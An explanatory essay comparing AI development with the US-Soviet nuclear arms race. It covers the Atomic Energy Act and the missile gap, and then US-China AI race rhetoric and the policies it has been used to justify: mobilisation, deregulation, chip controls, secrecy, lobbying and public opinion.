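# AI as a national security priority: the nuclear arms race comparison, national champions and market concentration

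## What was the nuclear arms race, and what is being compared with it?

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other. The best-known case is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ran from the late 1940s until the Soviet collapse in 1991. Politicians, officials and company executives now often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a similar race, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

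James Lewis, who writes on technology policy for CEPA, a research institute in Washington, traces the rise of the phrase "arms race" to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals competed to build warships. The phrase returned with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. The naval race is the simplest example. Germany built battleships to challenge the Royal Navy, and Britain built more to stay ahead.

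### The bomb and the state monopoly

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. Within months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. Some in the United States were refugees from Europe who feared that Germany would build one first, and they began keeping secrets before any government asked them to. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, the physicist Leo Szilard pressed colleagues from February 1939 to hold back papers on fission. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was screening such papers before publication. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong. They turned to heavy water instead and were short of it throughout the war.

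The US Army took over development of the atomic bomb in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. By the end of the war it had cost about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the workforce at well over 600,000 people. The government funded and directed the project, but industrial companies did much of the building. Groves recruited Union Carbide, General Electric, Westinghouse, Chrysler and dozens more, according to the Nuclear Museum.

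The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. The government covered the company's costs and any losses, paid it a fixed fee of one dollar, and kept all patent rights, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders wanted no profit from the Second World War. They gave up Hanford after the war, although the Secretary of War pleaded with them to stay.

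The German programme that had caused the alarm never came close to a bomb. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that Hitler decided against a crash effort in June 1942 because his advisers expected it to take three to four years. It still concludes that American scientists were right to press ahead, given how little they could know at the time.

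After the war, Congress turned the wartime arrangement into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material in the country (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and of every plant able to make enough of it for a weapon. It also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power, until the Commission chose to release it. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The FBI normally had to investigate employees of the Commission and its contractors before they could see the data.

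People remember the act for this monopoly and secrecy, but it also contains an antitrust clause. Congress told the Commission to refuse or attach conditions to any licence for the use of atomic energy that might "foster the growth of monopoly", and to report signs of monopoly to the Attorney General. The act gave the state ownership of the dangerous part of the industry and was meant to prevent any private firm from monopolising the rest.

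In practice, weapons took most of the Atomic Energy Commission's money and attention for two decades, according to Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983). Buck also notes that the Commission kept the Army's practice of hiring corporations to run its plants, which the government had previously done only in national emergencies.

Congress loosened the government's monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the United States, no longer the only country with the technology, had less need for extreme secrecy and more need for allies. The new act let companies own reactors, gave them wider access to technical data and made licences easier to get. Companies still could not own the fissionable material, and the government kept the weapons.

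### The Baruch Plan

The United States had meanwhile offered, on conditions, to give up the bomb. Early in 1946, a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its technical guide, drafted a plan for an international authority that would hold a worldwide monopoly over the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. The plan relied mainly on this ownership, where later treaties rely on inspection. The draft left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

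Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties to it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that he demanded that punishment for violators be "immediate and certain" and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning the weapons first and then discussing how to check compliance. The United States would not surrender its bombs until controls existed, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto or stop its own bomb project. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and it failed within weeks.

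This is close to what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to feel safer make its rival feel threatened and respond in kind. For example, American leaders kept the bomb partly as a guard against Soviet troops in Europe, and the American bomb gave Stalin a reason to hurry his own. But a pure security dilemma needs two sides that would accept a safe bargain if they could trust it, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted freedom from any outside control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined" because mistrust and conflicting interests were both severe enough that better diplomacy probably would not have saved it.

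The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb in reply, but on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. That autumn, with American troops fighting in Korea, the Commission began a three-year, three-billion-dollar expansion of its plants.

### The missile gap

By the late 1950s the race had moved on to the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union announced a successful test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind, and the supposed Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap".

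Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) published, reprints an internal history by two of the agency's analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter. They compare the forecast that the American intelligence agencies adopted in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
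|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The analysts had seen the Soviets keep testing their first ICBM and assumed they meant to deploy it widely. The rocket was too cumbersome for that, and Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and CIA papers that year presented this as fact.

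Some evidence cast doubt on the forecast at the time. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the already known test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA estimated that building a large missile force would take up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been visible somewhere. Air Force intelligence took the lack of confirmed sites as proof that American spying was missing them, and raised its estimates.

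Competition for money partly explains these overestimates. Each military service believed that estimates of Soviet strength would affect its share of the defence budget, and the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile scare, gave the highest figures. In the following year's estimate, the Army and Navy expected only about 50 launchers by mid-1961. Even that was twelve times too high, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, and all the services lacked sufficient evidence.

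In August 1960, the first fully successful American reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier flights by U-2 spy planes. The U.S. Department of State's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) shows that by September 1961, with satellite evidence available, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still estimated about 50. The revised forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125, and the true figure was 91. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser of the period, as remembering that the 1961 document gave "exactly four" Soviet missiles. Four matches the later count, but the document gave the range of 10 to 25. Ellsberg put the American force at about forty.

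The mistaken estimates of a missile gap seem to have enlarged and hastened a race that was already under way. After Sputnik the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, although Bird and Bird judge that the real gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably from 1959. But American ICBMs were in development before the scare, and the Soviet Union did have some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. A 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it, which seems about right even though the agency had its own reputation to protect.

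### Deterrence and non-proliferation

Both sides eventually built forces that could survive a surprise attack, with missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. The result was mutual deterrence. Each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so neither stood to gain by starting a war. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that once a state can strike back this way, further weapons add little to its security.

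The stockpiles kept growing anyway, in part because American and Soviet planners aimed at each other's weapons, so every new missile on one side became another target for the other. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. Most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s. Nine states held roughly 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, about 86 per cent of them American or Russian. The decline may not last. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, by two of the same researchers, reports that all nine states strengthened their arsenals in 2025.

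The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Policy that limits how many actors obtain a dangerous technology is called non-proliferation. Its main instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. The five have done much less on disarmament, and Kristensen and colleagues regard the nuclear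 states' plans to keep large arsenals indefinitely as contrary to the treaty's spirit.

### AI in late 2026

As of late 2026, private companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are their closest competitors, and companies in other countries trail both groups. The first difference Zaidi and Dafoe listed between AI and early nuclear technology is that states controlled and funded nuclear work in its first decades, while the private sector is likely to push AI forward whatever governments do.

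All these developers depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, and few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the data-centre capacity that other firms rent. Google also designs chips and trains its own frontier models.

Governments act on this industry mostly from outside, as customers, funders and regulators. The United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. China subsidises its own chip industry. Lewis, at CEPA, calls making AI tools "largely a business competition" and considers revenue and market share the best measures of who is ahead. This description fits the companies better than the governments,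 whose armed forces also want the technology.

Economists often class AI as a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy. Electricity is the usual example, since it both lights houses and powers factories. Because such a technology affects many markets, it matters who sells it. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The market for large passenger jets is highly concentrated because Airbus and Boeing build nearly all of them. Airbus is also a standard example of a national champion, a firm that a government favours or protects because it thinks the firm's success serves the nation. Several European governments supported Airbus in this way, lending it money to develop aircraft that could compete with American ones.

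The race argument combines these ideas. It is the claim that a country must adopt or avoid some policy because a rival state would otherwise lead in AI. Its strong form combines two claims, that AI is a contest between states like the nuclear one, with great danger for whoever falls behind, and that winning requires favouring a few firms. Either could be true without the other. European governments built up Airbus without an arms race in aircraft, and the United States built the first atomic bombs with a contractor that took a fee of one dollar and kept no patents.

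## Who compares AI to nuclear weapons, and what has the comparison changed in policy?

Some people compare AI to nuclear weapons to warn of its danger, and others to argue that their country should develop it first. In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence warning that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those who want their country to be first usually cite the Manhattan Project, and American officials have mostly used the comparison this way since 2024. The precedent helps their case because it comes from the part of nuclear history in which the United States finished first and its rival had barely started.

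### How the comparison spread

Talk of an AI race with China dates from 2017. That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a security conference that China would catch up by 2020 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* begins its timeline of such rhetoric with this speech.

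In the same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that the company would need billions in public money to keep up, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. One official later concluded that Altman's story was a sales pitch.

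Over the next few years companies mostly used the rivalry to resist rules or win contracts. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission under Schmidt recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Researchers disagree about the comparison. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the survival of the free world depended on beating the Chinese Communist Party to advanced AI. Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous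 fiction" and fears that acting on it could make it come true.

Officials formally adopted the comparison in November 2024. The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, suggested that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also suggested that the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Neither step would give the state ownership of the result, whereas the Atomic Energy Act gave it ownership of fissionable material. All twelve commissioners approved the report, including Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir,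 which sells AI software to armed forces. Commissioners were still pressing the proposal when Axios (2025) interviewed them in February.

On 28 February 2025 the new Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he told reporters, adding that the United States had to win this race as it had won the first (WPLN, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). He also spoke of an "AI arms race" and urged Americans not to be afraid of using energy to win it (WUOT, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, 2025). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman stood beside him at the news conference. At the event itself, scientists from nine national laboratories tried out models from OpenAI and Anthropic on research problems (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership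 during ORNL visit*).

In March, AI companies responded to a White House request for suggestions for an "AI Action Plan", which drew 8,755 comments according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The companies wrote at length about a race but said little about nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2025) used the interstate highway act of 1956 as its historical model and wanted Congress to pass a comparable law for power lines and pipelines. Anthropic (2025) wrote of strengthening America's "dominance and leadership". The White House plan, published in July, opened by declaring a race for global dominance.

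The Pentagon went furthest in acting on the idea of a race. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new title for the Secretary of Defense), signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026). The memo uses the phrase "AI arms race" once, in an instruction to buy systems whose components the military can add or replace without the original contractor's help. Hegseth uses the word "race" more often and draws practical conclusions from it. He says the armed forces must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. They should get new models within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute, and contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". Three days later Hegseth said in a speech that America had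 been running "a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", as New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance* reported.

### How China's government describes AI

In China, the State Council's 2017 plan also called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. The Review Commission sees China's subsidies for chips, robotics and AI as a bid for "global dominance in key sectors".

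Beijing's main AI policies, however, read more like plans for electrification. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national strategy, aims to spread AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

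These texts can't be taken entirely at face value. A government that trails in advanced chips has good reason to talk about cooperation, and it would be unlikely to disclose a secret weapons programme in a Five-Year Plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also all said they want to build AGI. But the government's actions mostly match these texts. It has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state-led AGI project would need. China is clearly competing hard in AI as an industry, but the case that it is running its own Manhattan Project is much weaker.

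People in China also pay attention to American rhetoric. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A single anecdote proves little, but a security dilemma would start this way, with one country's rhetoric weakening the case for restraint in the other.

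### Mobilisation: the Genesis Mission

Officials have used the race argument to justify four types of policy: mobilising public resources, removing regulation, denying technology to China, and putting AI research under secrecy or state control. It is often unclear whether the argument caused a policy or only helped win support for it. It helps to check whether the policy's backers wanted it before they brought up China, and whether it would still make sense if China had no AI industry.

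The Genesis Mission is the clearest attempt at mobilisation. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order signed on 24 November 2025, President Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department was to build a platform joining the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data, for training AI models and automating experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order provided no money, and all of it was subject to Congress approving funds.

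A year later, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to models (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Officials had picked 278 projects from over 5,000 applications by July (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), and the total reached 297 in October. One round of larger awards that month came to $159 million (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

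Both chambers of Congress refused the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November 2026 offered at most about $468 million for work on the Genesis Mission. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting it. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil also disputed reports that the department was diverting other research money to the mission.

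The Manhattan Project spent $2.2 billion, which is more than fifteen times as much in today's money, and nearly all of it went towards a single weapon. Genesis spreads its money over hundreds of projects in the hope of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. It also differs from the Review Commission's proposal, since its purpose is to use AI in the laboratory rather than to reach AGI first.

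The race argument looks more like a justification for Genesis than the reason for it. The national laboratories were already working with AI companies, and faster science would be worth having even without competition from China. Describing an open secret in Washington, Samm Sacks told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Genesis is a counterexample, because the argument did not persuade the people who control the money, at least not to provide the amount the White House requested.

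### Deregulation: the campaign against state AI laws

Companies were already citing competition with China to oppose state AI regulation before Trump returned to office. In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

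OpenAI made the same argument to the federal government in a March 2025 submission. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that China would gain from them, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return for relief from state rules on frontier models. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman had spent years asking for AI regulation.

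In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after opponents raised concerns about protecting children and states' rights. The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. The Action Plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. On 11 December Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the Commerce Department judged too burdensome. The order again cited a race with adversaries. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though, and California's new law on frontier developers took effect three weeks later.

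An earlier decision suggests that competition with China can give politicians a better reason for something they already meant to do. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was close behind. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But the Republican Party's platform had promised the repeal six months earlier.

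The same seems true of the state laws. Any company that sells across the country would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, regardless of what China does. A later section discusses the separate question of whether lighter rules make the country safer.

### Denial: advanced chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It said it was concerned that China would use them to modernise its armed forces. Transformer traces the policy to a small network of officials and researchers. It reports that the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance spread among senior officials after ChatGPT appeared that November. Transformer also discloses that its main funder paid for some of the institutes in this network.

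Just before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls worldwide with the "diffusion rule". The rule covered chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) argued that stronger controls are essential to national security.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, and its policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly that year. In April it blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In July it agreed to allow sales again, which the Commerce Secretary linked to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for a 25 per cent share.

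Both sides in this dispute appealed to the race but disagreed about what counts as winning. If the winner is whoever builds AGI first, keeping chips from China helps the United States. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so selling chips abroad became a way of competing. Nvidia, which profits from such sales, agreed.

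The 2022 chip controls are the strongest evidence that the race argument has changed policy. They cost American companies sales and would be pointless without a rival, although governments were keeping military technology from rivals long before anyone worried about AGI. The reversals of those controls had more to do with trade bargaining, revenue and Nvidia's persistence. The race argument can support both a ban and its repeal, so it gives officials little guidance on which to choose.

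### Secrecy and state control

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

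The race argument seems an unlikely cause here, because taking two leading American models off the market for nearly three weeks slows the United States in that race. Fear of what anyone might do with such models explains the decision better, and that fear has a nuclear precedent in the "restricted data" rules of 1946. But so little has been published about how the framework operates that any account of the motive is partly guesswork.

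A closer parallel with the early nuclear years appeared in December. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. Leo Szilard and other physicists similarly held back papers on fission in 1939 and 1940.

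Foreign intelligence services would certainly want such findings, but so would ordinary criminals, so the case for secrecy does not depend on a race. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser cited the existence of rivals as a reason to favour careful disclosure and to oppose slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

### Lobbying, and the companies' reply

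The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, has opposed the race argument the longest. Its *US-China AI Race* (2023) argued that industry and national security figures were using the rivalry to fend off antitrust law and privacy rules while seeking more state support.

Companies and investors have put money behind the argument. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that has raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that would, in its words, "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has two such committees and funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. Palantir and the data company Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and in the same period won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion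 for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. Most of the figures here come from Transformer.

Several of Trump's AI officials came from the same circle of companies and investors. The companies evidently think the argument is worth paying for, but none of this shows that lobbying decided a particular policy. The moratorium failed by 99 votes to 1 even though much of the industry supported it.

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that the rivalry is real. OpenAI conceded in its submission that R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but took it as evidence that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It added that the Chinese state can quickly direct data, energy and money to its developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. The companies are right that there is a rivalry,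 since the American leaders' closest competitors are Chinese.

Even a real rivalry with China does not settle which policies should follow, and three American companies each argued that winning the race required policies that suited their own business. OpenAI, which needs huge amounts of text for training, told the White House that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use copyrighted works freely and American ones could not. Anthropic, which buys chips but does not sell them, wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China. Nvidia, which sells chips, called the controls misguided.

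A partial exception is that Anthropic also asked the government to oversee national security tests of AI models, presumably including its own (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*). A company seeking only favours would probably have left out that request.

### Does the race argument persuade the public?

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). They told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three versions of a short news article. The first quoted a National Security Council official on the need to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic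 war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". They also weakly agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Agreement with one statement was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05), so many people apparently saw no conflict between the two.

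The articles had little effect on readers' opinions. The appeal to stay ahead of China did not noticeably raise support for military investment. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, lowering agreement with the investment statement by 27 per cent. Hawking's version carried much the same warning and did not have that effect, so the result warrants caution. Because all the participants had already read about an arms race, the experiment also could not show how the phrase itself affects opinion.

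More recent polls measure opinion without testing what persuades people. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. RAND asked how important it was for the United States "to be the world leader in AI development and use". On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 72 per cent chose 6 or higher and 37 per cent chose 10. The figures were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. RAND concluded that the public gives a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win.

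The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports less enthusiasm. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Only 43 per cent said extremely or very important, 34 per cent said somewhat important, and 22 per cent said not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 per cent to 34), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

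Pew also asked which country was more advanced in AI. Thirty-six per cent said China and 12 per cent said the United States, while most of the rest said the two were even or weren't sure. American companies had the most capable models at the time. In the late 1950s, Americans similarly believed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would prefer stricter rules for AI, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred the stricter rules. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters found a similar result when the tradeoff was a loss of competitiveness for American companies.

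These findings conflict less than they appear to from their headlines. RAND's 72 per cent includes lukewarm supporters who chose 6 out of 10. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" to its stronger answers gives 77 per cent, close to RAND's figure. The larger difference is that RAND and Pew asked about American leadership without mentioning a tradeoff, and most people will support a benefit presented that way. Change Research did present a tradeoff, and most voters would not give up stricter rules for American leadership. Its March 2025 survey found majorities for keeping the American lead, slowing China's progress and having stricter rules at home, so some respondents must have wanted both the lead and the rules.

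## How far is AI like nuclear weapons?

AI resembles nuclear weapons only in some respects, and each resemblance would support a different policy. If AI were mainly a weapon, a government would have good reason to own it. If it depended on a scarce material, governments could ration that material, as they do with plutonium. Anyone proposing a new Manhattan Project therefore has to show that AI has the features that made the first one sensible.

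### Purpose and builders

Both technologies have civilian and military uses. Fission powers reactors as well as bombs, and similar AI methods can find a tumour in a scan or a tank in a photograph. But the balance between civilian and military uses is very different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and that fission matters in international politics mainly because of the bomb. Most uses of AI are likely to be commercial, and many military uses, such as software that helps commanders make decisions, are not weapons.

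*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Such technologies can still overturn the balance of power. Scharre cites figures showing that in 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900, Europe had industrialised and its share was 62 per cent, while China's was 6 per cent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. The gains went to countries that used the new machines throughout their economies. State ownership on the model of the Atomic Energy Act would make sense if AI were mainly a weapon, but if AI is more like electricity, state ownership would shut out most of the users who make the technology valuable.

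The people building advanced AI reason somewhat like the atomic scientists. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for physicists' reasons for building something they knew could wipe out humanity, and found them "eerily similar" to arguments that AI developers make now. Their working conditions differ more. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, contrasts the isolation that the state imposed on Manhattan Project scientists with today's AI industry, where private companies lead and some publish their models for anyone to download. Washington hired DuPont as a contractor to make plutonium, for which DuPont had no other customer. Hiring AI companies the same way would be harder, because they sell to customers around the world and would have to give up most of that business to work in secret for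 the state.

### Chips and uranium

Training a frontier model takes a large number of advanced chips, just as a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. TSMC, the main manufacturer of these chips, relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 per cent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs.

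If chips are like uranium, the policy that follows is non-proliferation. Nuclear non-proliferation works by restricting exports and then inspecting what buyers do with the goods. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects power stations and research reactors to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have cited the agency as an example for AI. The European Leadership Network sees another parallel in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that agree on good practice for nuclear exports.

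The AI Frontiers essay rejects the whole approach. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if the members control something nobody else can get. Smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make equivalents. Better algorithms also get more out of each chip. And if free models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, keeping the best chips from a country won't deny it much. The essay instead favors copying bodies that set standards for technology everybody already has, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

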